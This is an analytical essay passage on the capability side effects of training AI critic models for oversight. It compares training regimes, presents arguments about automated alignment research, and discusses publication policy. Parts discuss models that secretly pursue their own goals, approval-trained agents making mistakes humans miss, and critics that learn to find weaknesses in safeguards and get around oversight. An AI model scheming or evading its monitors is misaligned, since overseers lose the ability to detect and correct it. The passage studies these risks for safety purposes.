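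Developing a method sooner can also benefit safety research by giving researchers more time with strong models before dangerous ones arrive. Suppose advancing today's systems by a year brings dangerous ones only half a year closer, because computing power and investment still take time to grow. Safety researchers then lose a year with weak models and gain half a year with strong ones. If a year of work on strong models is worth twice as much, they break even. Nobody has measured either number, so this is a reason to doubt that the harm is large, but not to think that faster progress is good.

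If developers would have trained the same critic anyway, the safety researcher isn't responsible for the gain in capability, but deserves no credit for the better oversight either. Guest and colleagues similarly argue that publicly funded work that mainly makes AI more useful may just replace work that companies would have paid for. The argument that developers would do it anyway therefore helps only researchers who add something developers would have neglected, such as an overseer of conduct that isn't needed to sell the product.

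### What the training replaces

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* measured both solving and judging after several kinds of training, so it shows unusually directly how much it matters what a developer would otherwise have done. For example, training on problems raised the average solving score by 3.3 points and lowered the average judging score by 4.1. The table compares preference training with three alternatives, treating judging as the safety gain and solving as the capability gain.

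| What the developer does | What it would have done otherwise | Solving | Judging | Net benefit is positive if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on preferences | No further training | +3.0 | +6.8 | X is below 2.3 |
| Trains on preferences | Train on problems | −0.3 | +10.9 | X has any value above zero |
| Trains on problems, then preferences | Train on problems only | +0.8 | +7.7 | X is below 9.6 |

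Compared with no further training, preference training clearly has a capabilities externality, and whether it is worthwhile depends on X. Compared with training on problems, it improves the balance whatever X is, because the model judges much better and solves no more problems. The strict rule would rule out preference training in the first comparison and allow it in the second, even though the trained model is the same.

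Few developers would give up training on problems, so the last row is probably the most realistic. In that row, adding training on preferences restores the judging ability that training on problems took away and slightly improves solving, but it also adds training time, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. Differences of 0.3 and 0.8 points between single runs could easily be chance.

*PhyCritic* allows a similar comparison on identical questions. The model trained to judge scored 9.5 points higher at judging than the one trained to solve, and 6.0 points lower at solving. This shifts the balance further towards oversight but also sacrifices more capability, which a company would be less willing to do.

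The limits on X in the table are less precise than they look because a point of judging isn't equivalent to a point of solving. If random guessing scores 50% on the judging tests, judging can also be measured as the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. The rise from 61.3% to 68.1% then becomes a rise from 22.6% to 36.2%, which is 13.6 points instead of 6.8, and the limit on X in the first row doubles to 4.5. Neither scale is the single correct one. The solving average has the same problem, since it combines multiple-choice tests with tests on which guessing rarely works.

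The scores also don't measure how much harm is avoided or caused. Choosing the better description of a photograph is a different task from catching an AI agent that is hiding what it does. If skill at the first task doesn't carry over to the second, the 6.8 points could have no value for safety.

Better judging is also partly a capability. LLaVA-Critic-R1 scored higher when it could choose among its own answers, and a developer who uses the judge this way turns some of the safety gain into a capability gain. Only the comparison with problem training doesn't require weighing safety gains against capability gains, and it too would be less favourable to critic training if the better judge were then used to select answers or train other models.

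### Overseers for automated research

Some gain in capability is easier to justify if people will soon need AI overseers. Jan Leike, who then co-led a team at OpenAI working on the alignment of highly capable AI, made this case in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He didn't want to create models that could do machine-learning research, but he expected them to arrive regardless and wanted to use them for safety work at least as much as for capabilities work. A lab that gives safety research to AI systems needs some way to check the results, and a critic that can do this might well justify a small gain in general capability, such as a few points on a maths test.

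Christiano's post adds a practical objection to the strict rule. Researchers who avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful might do no engineering at all, and would then lack the experience to put their ideas into practice.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to doubt that oversight will be good enough. They argue that having each generation of AI agents help establish that the next one is safe could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent attempts sabotage. Much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far an honesty test predicts what a model will do once people rely on it. Agents trained to win human approval on such tasks will make the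 mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

Bowkis and colleagues think that capabilities research has fewer hard-to-check tasks than alignment research, because a benchmark score quickly shows whether a change has worked. Most of the gains in checking came from training on material with known labels, such as maths answers, program tests and planted errors. Critics trained this way should help most where results are easy to check, so they should be more useful for capabilities research. They could speed up both fields but still widen the gap between them, which weakens the case for critique training as a form of differential progress.

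Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't confirm that practice on easy-to-check tasks carries over to hard ones unless they can judge performance on the hard ones. Results from easier cases aren't encouraging. The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained hardly improved on new kinds of lie, and several judges did badly when the format of the judging task changed.

Even if a critic judged every paper correctly, an overall assessment based on those papers could be badly wrong. Suppose ten papers each test the same model for scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the model was initially as likely to be scheming as not, ten independent passes reduce the chance that it is scheming to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

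Now suppose all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every time. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten tests is then

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that this model is scheming is 0.101/1.101 ≈ 9%, about ninety times higher than before. A critic that examined the papers one at a time could find no mistake in any of them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of scalable oversight, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, don't deal with this problem satisfactorily.

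They propose further oversight research, including tests on questions that experts can settle and non-experts can't, and on finished research projects too recent for the model to have seen. A critic's success on these tests would be better evidence of a safety gain than success on ProcessBench.

A better overseer can also make matters worse by encouraging deployment. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose the developer would gain 10 units from a release and lose 100 from an accident, while society as a whole would gain 30 and lose 1,000. At a 20% risk of an accident, the developer expects to lose 20, more than it would gain, so it holds the system back. A good overseer cuts the risk to 5%, which reduces the developer's expected loss to 5, so it releases the system.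 Society then gains 30 but expects to lose 50, which leaves it worse off than if the system had been held back. Guest and colleagues' remedy is governance, such as a licence that regulators can refuse, rather than weaker oversight.

### Improving safety-relevant abilities on purpose

In 2026 some safety researchers proposed deliberately improving the abilities that would make AI systems better at alignment research, particularly philosophical and conceptual reasoning. Companies already put so much effort into mathematics, programming and AI research that outsiders can add little, but few people train models to reason well about questions that have no answer key. A small group might therefore make a large difference. Since alignment depends on such questions, improving this reasoning could be differential progress even though it raises a capability.

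Opponents reply that AI research has the same bottleneck. Choosing a promising experiment or inventing a new architecture also takes judgment that can't be checked against an answer key. A technique developed for philosophy might work just as well for these tasks. The prompt "let's think step by step", for example, improved reasoning on many kinds of problem. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as passing laws. And alignment research may be held back by a lack of trust in the model rather than a lack of skill, since people can't rely on the conclusions of a model they don't trust.

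Opponents also argue that if the work overlaps with ordinary capabilities research, it is odd to claim both that the work is easy and that companies have already made all the easy gains. Supporters answer that a neglected skill can be easy to improve even if it draws on common ones. For example, someone could greatly improve a model's command of a rare language without making its arguments any better in English.

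The experiments on oversight training partly support each side. Practice at judging carried over to other fields in the study by Duo and colleagues, but it did not help UnifiedReward-Think with physical reasoning. Neither experiment trained philosophical reasoning, and both used models far smaller than today's best.

The more serious externality may be in skills that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the systems that monitor and contain AI. One can't argue that developers would have trained these skills anyway. A critic trained to find weaknesses in safeguards is useful to the people who maintain them, but it has also practised what a model would need to do to get around them. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge wouldn't reveal this, so a developer who trains such a critic should test whether it has become better at evading oversight. The developer also has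 good reason to keep the critic's weights separate from those of the model it watches.

### Whether to publish

A method for training critics can help other developers both supervise their models and build more capable ones. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* considers the same problem for research into the inner workings of models. It finds no general answer, because the decision to publish depends on how much the work helps alignment compared with capabilities. It recommends publishing work widely unless the work could greatly advance capabilities, in which case researchers should first show it to a few trusted people and organisations.

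Guest and colleagues suggest something similar for findings that could serve both purposes. They name the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible channels. They also warn that restricted sharing will often be the wrong choice, because it makes a finding harder to check and build on.

By a rough calculation, openness is better than secrecy. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and the two groups are equally able. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by at most about 10%. If keeping results secret halves the pace of safety research, that slowdown is much larger than the capabilities speedup of under 10% that secrecy prevents. Like the estimate of 1%, this is an average, and a recipe that clearly improves frontier models could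 be an exception.

Outside checking has been especially valuable for critique training. Shao and colleagues, using random rewards, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, testing on Llama, showed how much some gains depend on the model. If a few companies had kept the original methods private, their staff might still believe the effects are larger than the evidence supports. Secrecy would protect little now anyway, because the basic recipes for training verifiers and judges are public.

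Companies may also withhold oversight methods because the methods improve their products. This is the worst outcome for differential progress, because the company's own models become more capable while its competitors, whose models also need supervising, learn nothing about how to supervise them. A company could reduce the harm by publishing what its critic models miss, how it tested them and how much their other abilities changed, even if it kept the training method secret. Other developers would then learn how far to trust such models, and outsiders could see how much the training affected general capabilities.

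A company that restricts the use of its newest models for capabilities research must also decide whether training a critic counts as capabilities research. An exemption for all safety work would let staff train a verifier on mathematics and then build the next generator from it, as DeepSeek did. A rule based on how the critic is used would be harder to abuse. It could exempt a critic that only supervises, and end the exemption as soon as the critic's weights or verdicts are used to train another model.
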